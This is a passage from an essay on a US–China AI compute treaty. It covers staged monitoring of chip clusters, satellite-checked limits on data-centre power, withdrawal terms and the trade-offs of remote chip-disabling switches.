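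The biggest step is from the third stage to the fourth. The full agreement would ban large training runs and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. The gain from cheating and the harm it does would both rise sharply, so reliable checks would matter more. Negotiators could divide this step too, by starting with an agreement to monitor the largest data centres without limiting what they do. Inspectors would then learn how often their methods failed while failures still did little harm.

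A much coarser limit could also come earlier. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a deal with China on how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Satellites and electricity records could check much of this without anyone entering a laboratory, so even a state that would give almost no access might agree. Computing power could still grow under the limit, because new chips do more with the same power. If efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, a country that replaced its old chips could have about 2.6 times as much computing power after two years without building any new data centres. The limit would still slow the growth of the largest sites, and a violation would be hard to hide.

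To prevent a sudden exit, the draft agreement requires a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Smaller states might be forced to comply, but it is hard to see who would force the United States or China, short of the attacks on AI facilities that the draft allows as a last resort. Scher and colleagues mention firmer arrangements that they left out of the text. The two countries could install switches that let either permanently disable the other's chips, or keep key equipment in third countries that could seize it if one of them withdrew.

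Those arrangements would address the weakness of the Iran deal by making a promise harder for a later government to cancel. They would also give each side the power to cripple the other's AI industry by mistake, or in a crisis that had nothing to do with AI. A state that worries about showing an inspector its server logs is unlikely to give a rival that power. Chips that stop working unless both governments renew their licences every few months would be somewhat safer, because a mistaken refusal to renew would stop the chips without destroying them.
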